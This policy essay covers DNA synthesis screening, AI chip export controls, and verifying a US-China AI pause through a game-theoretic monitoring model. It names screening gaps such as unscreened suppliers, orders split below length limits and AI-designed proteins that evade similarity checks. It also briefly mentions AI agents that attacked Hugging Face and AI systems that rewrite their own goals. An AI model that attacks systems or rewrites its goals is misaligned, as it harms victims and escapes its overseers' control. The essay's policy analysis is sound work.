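Governments can control synthetic DNA and advanced chips even when they cannot stop knowledge from spreading. Nobody can recall a file once people have copied it, but making a virus from a genetic sequence still requires DNA, and training a frontier model requires tens of thousands of specialised chips. Governments likewise kept controlling plutonium after the way a nuclear bomb works was no longer secret.

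This strategy suits only a few goods. Suppliers must be few enough for an authority to supervise them all, and buyers must have no easy substitute. Inspectors must also be able to detect dangerous purchases, which is hard when they look like millions of innocent ones. Bombers have used fertiliser, for example, but farmers buy it by the tonne and no government could question them all.

Synthetic DNA looks like a good candidate for control because a supplier can see from an order both what someone wants and who wants it, as IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* points out. The funder Sentinel Bio reviewed more than 200 other physical chokepoints and then decided to put more effort into DNA, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026).

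The weak point in screening DNA orders is the number of suppliers, because a buyer with bad intentions needs only one that doesn't screen. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that outsiders can identify screening at only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide. Others may screen without advertising it, and Mehta and Hopkins say that the major suppliers commonly screened by 2024.

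### How a supplier screens an order

Suppliers differ in the details, but a careful one goes through these steps:

1. The customer sends the sequence as a text file, along with a name, an institution and a delivery address.
2. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins.
3. The supplier checks who the customer is. If the software has found a match, staff also look into the institution and the intended use.
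4. The supplier makes the DNA, delays the order until it gets better answers, or refuses.
5. It keeps a record of the order and the decision.
6. It reports suspicious orders to the authorities, which in the United States usually means the FBI.

In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a piece of the smallpox genome and had it sent to a house in London. The piece was 78 letters long, or 0.04% of the genome's roughly 185,000 letters (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). The order showed that nobody was checking such purchases, but it did not show that a terrorist could buy smallpox by post.

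Three years later, suppliers disagreed about how much checking they could afford. One group wanted human experts to examine the closest match to each order. Two of the largest companies, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed automatically comparing orders with a prepared list, which would be quicker and cheaper but would miss more. They dropped the idea within months, after critics called it weaker than what many companies already did. Cost remained a problem because the price of synthetic DNA keeps falling without a matching drop in the cost of an expert's time.

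A supplier that skips screening can therefore charge less and deliver sooner. For this reason, Jason Gammack, an executive at a company that makes synthetic DNA, wants the government to regulate his industry. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he says responsible suppliers have agreed on common rules but can only ask one another to follow them. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organisation placed orders that careful checks should have stopped. Most of the suppliers approached filled the orders, including nearly all the participating members of the industry's own screening consortium.

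*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those recognise a particular dangerous order. Then 72% of all suppliers would stop it, and a buyer who picked one at random would have a 28% chance of success. With four attempts, the chance would rise to 73% (1 − 0.72^4). Reporting a refused order therefore matters almost as much as refusing it, because the chance would stay at 28% if the first refusal led to a report and a visit from the police.

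Monrad and colleagues also want policies to leave a bad actor unsure which suppliers might let an order through. This is hard to reconcile with official certification, because researchers have to know which suppliers the government has approved, and anyone who knows that can work out which ones it hasn't approved.

### What AI does to the sequence check

Most screening software flags sequences that resemble known threats. AI can design proteins that do the same job as a natural one but resemble it less, so this software may miss them. After researchers demonstrated the problem, major suppliers updated their methods. In later tests, the updated programs still differed in how well they worked, particularly on short pieces of DNA, according to Zakaria and colleagues.

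The longer-term remedy is to screen sequences for what they do as well as what they resemble. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been developing tests of whether screening software can do this, and Mehta and Hopkins call the results encouraging. Screening by function should stay useful longer than a list of sequences, but it requires predicting what an unfamiliar sequence will do, which biologists often cannot.

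A supplier can find out whether a customer's laboratory exists even when the sequence ordered is unfamiliar. This is a good reason to check every customer, including those whose orders match nothing on the list.

### The American policy of November 2026

In 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework that required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump's order on biological research gave the White House 90 days to revise or replace the framework. While researchers waited, nobody could be sure what the old framework still required. Its stricter second stage was due on 13 October 2026. Less than two weeks before that date, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not published the guidance it had promised.

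The replacement, known as NSTM-6, came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological weapons, describes what has changed:

| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest sequence a supplier must screen | 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA and RNA), falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
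| Screening software | The supplier chose it and vouched for its own compliance | NIST must verify it, and tests suppliers with mock orders |
| Benchtop machines, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory | Covered when sold | Must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | The screening service also reports flagged orders directly to the authorities |

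Suppliers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes effect in phases and will be in full force in October 2027.

The biggest improvement is that someone other than the supplier will test whether the screening works. Under the old framework, according to a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, suppliers could use commercial, open-source or home-made software. A company could therefore follow the rules with a program that missed a great deal.

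The penalties fall on researchers and their institutions. A violation can end federal funding immediately and bar new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. Compliance also affects payments under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who defrauds it. Universities will probably require staff to buy DNA through a central office, which would slow researchers down but make forbidden purchases hard to hide.

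The policy does not apply to companies, private laboratories or individuals without federal money. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Much of that work presumably takes place in reputable companies that already use careful suppliers. The few people who would buy DNA to do harm matter most for Persson and Savulescu's argument, and they are unlikely to have federal funding. The policy affects them only if suppliers find it simpler to screen every customer. Suppliers that sell to both federally funded and private customers may well do so, but those that sell only to private customers have little reason to.

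*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on an article in *Science*, gives the reactions of three American experts. Drew Endy of Stanford University regards the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress, but worries that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomes the policy. His main concern is that a buyer could split a purchase into pieces below the 50-nucleotide limit and spread them among suppliers, each of which sees only its own orders. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that people can alter organisms in many ways without ordering synthetic DNA, and that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back old ones.

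To address Esvelt's objection, suppliers would have to compare their orders, which they dislike doing because a customer's sequence is often a trade secret. The second stage of the 2024 framework would have required a way to detect short pieces that fit together, but a supplier can check only the orders it receives. A screening service shared by many companies could check across their orders, and NSTM-6's requirement to use verified screeners may lead small suppliers to use such services.

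Endy's concern about NIST may be the most urgent. The policy requires NIST to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test software and suppliers, all "subject to the availability of funding". If NIST has verified too few screeners by October 2027, the government will have to postpone the policy or leave researchers with almost nowhere to buy DNA. The EU postponed its high-risk AI duties for much the same reason.

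### Laws that would cover every buyer

Only Congress can require screening for the whole American market. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make suppliers screen all orders and customers, and would set up a place at NIST to test new biosecurity tools (Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists a House bill with a similar purpose, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 31 August and was still there in the latest record.

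Both bills will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. NTI wants lawmakers to combine them early next year into one law that covers suppliers, resellers and makers of benchtop machines, with binding rules within a year and a review every two years. The prospects are better than for most AI bills. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter in favour of compulsory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). The AI companies give up very little by supporting a rule that wouldn't apply to them. The DNA companies' support is more impressive, though Mehta and Hopkins warn that large suppliers can afford compliance more easily than small ones and might shape the rules to suit themselves.

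California already has a law on where its public universities buy synthetic genes. Assembly Bill 1864, introduced in February 2026, sought to require screening by suppliers and equipment makers more generally. Gammack credits California for acting but thinks buyers could easily get round rules that vary from state to state.

The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. The rules would apply to every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU, require benchtop machines to have screening built in, and allow fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. The Act is expected to be adopted in 2027, and national governments would then have to enforce it. The United Kingdom has only voluntary guidance, issued in October 2024, which covers sequences, customers and benchtop machines. New Zealand included compulsory screening in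 a bill on gene technology, but that bill has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. A separate bill on screening might have passed more easily.

These laws would also affect suppliers elsewhere. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell to them. They think an American law could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. It would have much less effect on suppliers with no American customers. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, about 34% of the world's suppliers are in China, although some of the largest, including BGI, have joined the industry consortium and say they screen.

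Cost keeps many suppliers in poorer countries from screening orders, and often no law there requires it. Researchers interviewed in 15 African countries reported that the companies they used did little or no screening. Zakaria and colleagues fear that if rich countries demand the most advanced methods at once, such suppliers will give up on screening. The group proposes starting with a basic sequence check, a few questions to the customer and a record of each order. These steps would stop fewer skilled attackers than NSTM-6's standards would, but introducing them at several hundred suppliers that don't screen now might prevent more harm than improving the checks at those that already do.

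### Why training a model takes so many chips

Training a model consists mostly of multiplying enormous tables of numbers. Ordinary processors do a few of these multiplications at a time, and AI chips do thousands at once. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. In practice a company might get 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. The time that n such chips need for a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which the American state laws on frontier models begin to apply, is

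10^26 ÷ (n × 4 × 10^14) seconds

With 32,000 chips this takes about three months. A desktop processor that managed 10^12 operations per second would need about three million years.

Advanced chips meet the conditions for a bottleneck better than synthetic DNA does. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest patterns. The nearest substitutes for Chinese buyers are chips from Chinese companies such as Huawei, which are less powerful and in shorter supply. A single chip is easy to smuggle, but 32,000 fill a large building and use as much electricity as a town, so some people hope to verify a pause in AI development by counting chips.

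The controls also work against themselves, because the harder it is for Chinese companies to buy American chips, the more they will pay for Chinese ones. Once buyers have a good substitute, the bottleneck disappears. Supporters of chip sales therefore argue for keeping China dependent on American technology. Critics answer that China will develop its own chips anyway and can use the American ones in the meantime.

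### Export licences and their enforcement

The US Department of Commerce keeps a list of goods that a company may not send to certain countries without a licence. The list sets performance limits for chips. An exporter whose product exceeds them has to apply, naming the buyer and the intended use. Commerce consults other departments before it grants the licence, attaches conditions or refuses. American rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so they can apply to a chip sent from Taiwan to China. A separate Entity List names companies that need a licence even for goods others can buy freely, and Commerce usually refuses it.

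Any fixed limit on performance gives manufacturers a reason to design a product just below it. In October 2022, the United States set its first broad limits on AI chip sales to China, based partly on how quickly the chips could exchange data. Nvidia responded with the H800, whose slower connections made it legal to sell there. The United States tightened the limits a year later, but by then Chinese companies had bought many H800s. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 of them.

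In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November 2026. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. If all 880,000 had been H200s working together, they could have completed a training run of 10^26 operations in a little over three days.

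None of those chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. The licences still show that the strictness of an export control depends on whoever grants the exceptions. A *New York Times* investigation found that the approved buyers and server makers included firms tied to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military.

A developer can also use a chip without importing it. Chinese companies have rented time on restricted chips in data centres abroad, which the rules on shipping chips did not prevent. Commerce issued an interim rule on such rentals on 16 November 2026, four years after the first broad limits.

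Enforcement has been slow even where the law was clear. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. According to the *Times*, Commerce agents spent months investigating until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026 it put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List. The listing will make it much harder for them to buy more chips, but it will not recover any that have already reached China.

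Congress may take some of these decisions away from the administration. At the start of December, lawmakers were circulating wording from four chip bills that they hoped to add to the annual defence bill, and House leaders of both parties supported adding some chip restrictions. The latest version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would indefinitely bar Chinese customers from buying the most powerful chips or using them remotely, according to Lau and colleagues. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to include a way to confirm their location. Nvidia has already said it will make some overseas cloud companies verify where their chips are. Location checks are a cheap way to counter smuggling, but they would not stop Chinese customers from renting chips that stay where they are allowed to be.

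### One order and 32,000 chips

On paper, the chip controls are stronger than the rules on DNA, and they have been in force for longer.

| | Screening under NSTM-6 | Chip export controls |
|---|---|---|
| In time? | In full force only in October 2027, with older benchtop machines left in use | In force since 2022, but with a gap for rented chips until November 2026 |
| Who is covered? | Researchers with federal funding, and the suppliers who want their business | Exporters in the United States and many abroad, but not American companies that train models at home |
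| Enforced? | Strong penalties, which depend on tests that NIST has yet to set up | Licences and blacklists, weakened by slow investigations and changes of policy |

The rules on DNA have to be more reliable than export controls on chips, however, because export controls can work even if some chips keep getting through, while a single missed DNA order could be enough for a catastrophe. Suppose each control stops 90% of what it should. A developer who wanted 32,000 smuggled chips would get 3,200, so a three-month training run would take two and a half years, and by then the model would be far behind its rivals. But a buyer whose dangerous DNA order was among the 10% that got through would have everything they ordered. Screening must therefore work together with other barriers, such as the need for laboratory skill, which defeated most of Active Site's beginners.

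The two controls also affect different groups. Screening keeps materials away from individuals and small groups, so it directly lowers N, the number of people with the means to cause a catastrophe. Chip controls influence which countries can build the most capable models and how soon, but they hardly affect a lone poisoner, who can use a model that somebody else has trained. They also do little to limit the overall speed of AI development, since American companies can still buy as many chips as they can afford. A government could limit that speed by also controlling how many chips its own companies buy, but the United States wrote its controls to stay ahead of China.

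Better training methods will make chip controls less effective, as they do the compute thresholds in AI law. If efficiency triples each year, a developer who needs 32,000 chips today will need about 3,600 in two years. Better methods do not shorten a virus's genome in the same way, so DNA screening should lose its value more slowly, provided that the screening software keeps up and benchtop DNA synthesizers stay under control.

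### Why human enhancement has no bottleneck

Cognitive enhancement does not depend on a single product the way synthetic biology depends on DNA. Many factories around the world make methylphenidate and modafinil, and someone who cannot get one stimulant can usually find another. The pills are small, cheap and easy to post, and millions of patients have a legitimate need for them.

Embryo selection is even harder to control in this way. Fertility clinics already have the embryos, ordinary sequencing machines can read the DNA, and the prediction is a calculation on a file that parents can send abroad. A government could license clinics, as Britain does, but it would then be regulating a medical service found in most countries rather than a scarce good. Consumer brain stimulators are also hard to control this way because they need little more than a battery, some wires and electrodes.

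Among cognitive enhancements, brain implants come closest to being controllable in the same way, because few companies make them and only a surgeon can fit one. In October 2026 the US Treasury proposed a rule on American investment in countries of concern that treats the development or production of brain-computer interfaces as a prohibited technology. National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* reports that the proposal also covers robots and software for automated laboratories. Such a rule would keep American money out of a foreign company, but it wouldn't limit what that company or an American one could sell. If implants ever made healthy scientists much better at their work, a government could control the implants through manufacturers and hospitals, but it would have to do so before many countries had learned to make them.

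## Agreements between rival states

A government that slows its AI developers, or bans an enhancement that a rival permits, may fall behind that rival. If two governments both reason this way, both will race, even though each would prefer that neither did. An agreement could prevent this, but neither will trust it without a way to tell whether the other is cheating.

Restraint by one country can make the world less safe. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates a leading country that caps its monthly risk of losing control of AI while a rival races on. The cap lowers the leader's own chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65% but raises the world's from 80% to 97%. The leader slows down most when its models are most dangerous, which gives the rival, whose safety research is weaker, time to catch up. If the leader instead doesn't slow down but serves fewer customers, raising safety research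 to a quarter of its computing power, the world's risk falls to 57%.

### What made earlier agreements checkable

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and bans its other members from having them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the records of power stations and laboratories against their own measurements, seal containers, and leave cameras running between visits. The agency sets its detection goals according to how long a state would need to turn the material into a bomb. It treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough for one bomb. It aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month, because a well-prepared state could make it into a weapon in weeks. It allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing.

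Inspectors who visited only declared sites missed Iraq's secret programme, which came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. Many states have since given the agency wider powers, including the right to take samples that can reveal undeclared work. Inspectors found in 1992 that North Korea's plutonium declarations were inconsistent, but other governments never found a response that worked. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

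The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals works without inspectors in factories. Governments report how much of each chemical they make, import and export, and the treaty restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. Scientists can also measure the chemicals in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although production should have ended by 2010. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell. The ozone layer could tolerate several years of undetected cheating, but a secret AI training run would have to be detected far sooner.

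The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing and producing biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet leaders signed the treaty and then greatly expanded their weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many at institutes presented as civilian. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

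Plutonium and CFCs leave physical traces that outsiders can measure. A biological weapons laboratory can use the same equipment as a vaccine laboratory, and its staff can destroy a culture before inspectors arrive. AI training falls in between, because a data center is hard to hide but outsiders cannot see what its chips are computing.

### How long a pause on AI could last

The AI Futures Project has proposed a "Plan A", under which the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Gan asks how long such an agreement could hold before cheating became too tempting.

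In his model, capability runs from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. One country leads and the other follows. The follower's progress each month is

own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second part represents knowledge that spreads from the leader. This knowledge closes a share δ of the gap each month (10.6% in the main example). The follower starts six months behind, a gap of about 0.058, so it gains about 0.0062 a month from the leader's knowledge and 0.0014 from its own research. This means 81% of its progress comes from the leader.

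If the leader stops, the follower learns less from it as the gap closes and has to cover the last stretch mostly by itself. If its own research stayed at a constant rate a, it would close a gap of G in

(1 ÷ δ) × ln(1 + δG ÷ a)

months, which is about 16 with these numbers. Its research actually speeds up as its computing power grows and its models improve, so it catches up in 12 months. That is still twice the original lead.

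If both countries pause and the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to discover this and restart before the follower overtakes it. The time available, which Gan calls the response window, is the catch-up time minus the time a restart takes. While both countries honour the pause, the capability gap stays the same but both keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

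Whether either country cheats depends on what it expects to gain. In the main example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that breaks out secretly gets 3.2 if the other does not respond in time, and the one left waiting gets 0.6. If the other country does respond in time, both are back in the race. With p as the chance of discovery in time, cheating doesn't pay if

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

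so p has to be at least 32%. If monitoring would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of discovery within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Reaching 32% then takes a rate of at least 0.383 ÷ w. Monitoring at rate m costs each country 27m, and each gains 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing. Neither will pay more for monitoring than it gains, so the agreement can hold only if

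27 × 0.383 ÷ w ≤ 1.5

which requires a window of at least 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The agreement lasts until month 18.9, when the window reaches 6.89 months and at least one country would rather race than pay for the monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, when too little of the planned three-year pause remains for a secret programme to catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement. If they need two months to restart, the agreement ends earlier, at month 10.9.

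An agreement is harder to reach between more equal rivals. A follower six months behind, with as much computing power as the leader and no need to learn from it, would catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement could start at the original cost of monitoring, but one could at half that cost. However, if the follower also promises to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors can verify this, cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable, and the agreement lasts to month 25.5.

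### How much to trust the dates

The inputs are illustrative assumptions. Several come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, including the 12-month catch-up time and the 75% chance of catastrophe if the leader develops at full speed. Gan says that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and on control of AI. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and says he checked all the output. A reader could more easily find an error in the algebra than a wrong guess about how much a government wants to win.

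The dates depend heavily on the assumed risks, so month 18.9 is not a reliable date to plan a treaty around. When Gan replaces the risks he chose for the game with those from his simulation, a race is so dangerous at first that the leader would stay paused even if it caught the follower cheating, so nothing deters the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a threat to resume development becomes believable, and the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, cooperation is worth less and lasts only a few days.

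The shrinking window is a more robust result because it follows from the growth of computing power during the pause, not from what either government values. The window would shrink more slowly if the agreement limited both the use of chips and their number, which inspectors would be counting anyway. In the model, it would stop shrinking if computing power stopped growing.

A 32% chance of discovery is also a low standard. Cheating would not be worth the risk for a government with these values, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To discover 90% of breakouts in time, even at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring for a gain of 1.5.

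Gan's simulations also show why the attempt might be worth making. If both countries pause for a year while safety research continues, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to 27%, and a two-year pause lowers it to 7%. But this assumes that the danger ends when the first country finishes developing its AI, perhaps because that country can then defend everyone. If the other country's AI stays dangerous until that country finishes too, the chance of catastrophe is still 79% with a two-year pause.

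### Whether inspections would expose secrets

Gan cites work by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can itself threaten a country's security. His own figure for monitoring counts only the resources it uses. Suppose inspections also reveal secrets worth 0.3 to each country, a fifth of its gain from cooperating, whether or not anybody cheats. Each country would then accept monitoring only if it used resources worth at most 1.2. The window would have to be at least 8.6 months, and the agreement would last about 12 months instead of 18.9. If the secrets were worth more than about 0.64, no agreement would be possible even at the start.

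The leader also has reason to worry that inspections could help the follower catch up by revealing how the leader trains its AI systems. In the model, halving the spread of knowledge lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, so leaks would shorten it.

Earlier agreements let rival states check a great deal while revealing little. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. They measured and sometimes X-rayed what left the factory, without access to the production line. But in 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would put biodefence work and trade secrets at risk without catching cheats.

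Inspectors could verify a complete halt to AI training in much the same way as the missile factory. They would count the chips, check that nobody had moved them, and use electricity meters and records of data traffic to confirm that no large group of chips was training a model. They would not need access to model weights or code. But Gan's pause lets safety research continue, which also involves training models. To tell safety research from capability research, inspectors would have to look at the work itself, which is what both countries would most want to hide. A complete halt would therefore be easier to verify, but less safety research would get done during it.

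### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China have started to talk about AI but have not agreed to pause anything. In September 2026 they prepared for their first official talks devoted to AI since President Trump returned to office, according to *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026). Later that month, after Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council confirmed both in almost the same words but kept the term AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

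Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would call for using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. For example, Washington might or might not have had to report it if the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese bank instead. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". Both governments also have to send the right people to talks. In Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

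Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA, the American state broadcaster, reports that no written statement from the talks included this. In the interview quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "no major military operation". The second version would let an autonomous drone choose its own target in a small operation. In 2024, President Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing. Neither agreement includes a way to check compliance.

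Xi publicly called for closer coordination to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). But at the same summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports. Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

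Neither government wants a general slowdown. Trump has said he wants to keep the American lead. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's September essay as fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). The ministry was objecting to his warnings about China and his support for limits on chip sales, so its reply does not show how Beijing would respond to a pause that bound both countries.

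Chinese advisers were blunter at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount." But Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. This is fairly close to Amodei's proposal to limit AI that builds its own successors, and a narrow agreement on such systems looks more achievable than a general pause. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute on AI strategy, wants the two countries to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

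By early December it was unclear whether the dialogue or the incident channel was working. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Slow progress would not be unusual, since Moscow and Washington signed their first treaty limiting missiles nine years after setting up their hotline in 1963. But the two governments probably have less time than that because of how quickly developers are advancing AI.

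### Agreements on pathogens and human enhancement

An agreement on dangerous pathogen research would face the problem that defeated the Biological Weapons Convention, which is that a secret laboratory is small and looks like a lawful one. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. AI could compare a country's declarations with its scientists' publications and its equipment purchases. This might have drawn suspicion to some of the Soviet bioweapons institutes, but it could not reveal what happens inside a closed military site.

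States may have less reason to cheat on agreements about biological research than on those about AI, though, because a virus that spreads between people would also reach the country that made it. In Gan's example, if the payoff from cheating were 2.6 instead of 3.2, a 6% chance of discovery would be enough to deter it. Countries could therefore agree to ban the most dangerous experiments and to report laboratory accidents promptly, even with weak inspections. But the risk to their own people may not deter every government. Soviet leaders evidently thought biological weapons were worth having, and a government with a vaccine for its own population might too.

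Agreements can also oblige states to control their own citizens. A 2004 UN Security Council resolution requires every country to have laws that keep biological, chemical and nuclear weapons away from private groups. A similar duty to screen DNA orders would be unusually easy to verify. A joint team could place test orders with suppliers in each country and see which suppliers filled them, without having to enter a laboratory or learn a state secret. Screening would also directly affect the individuals and small groups at the centre of Persson and Savulescu's argument, whereas a pause on AI training would affect them only indirectly.

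Heritable editing is harder to detect because an edited gene may look the same as a natural variant, and compulsory tests on children would be grossly intrusive. Countries could instead agree to inspect clinics, register all research on human embryos, and punish doctors who treat patients abroad to get round a ban at home. In 2021 an expert committee of the World Health Organization recommended an international registry and a way for people to report illegal or unsafe work, but neither is binding on governments.

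The time available to respond partly makes up for this. A child born from a secret programme would need more than 20 years to become a scientist. If a rival had 20 years to respond, and cheating were as tempting as in Gan's example, an agreement would need a twentieth of the monitoring that an AI pause needs at the start. An effective drug would leave rivals no such time. A government could give it to its weapons scientists within days, and inspectors could not realistically find out whether they had taken it.
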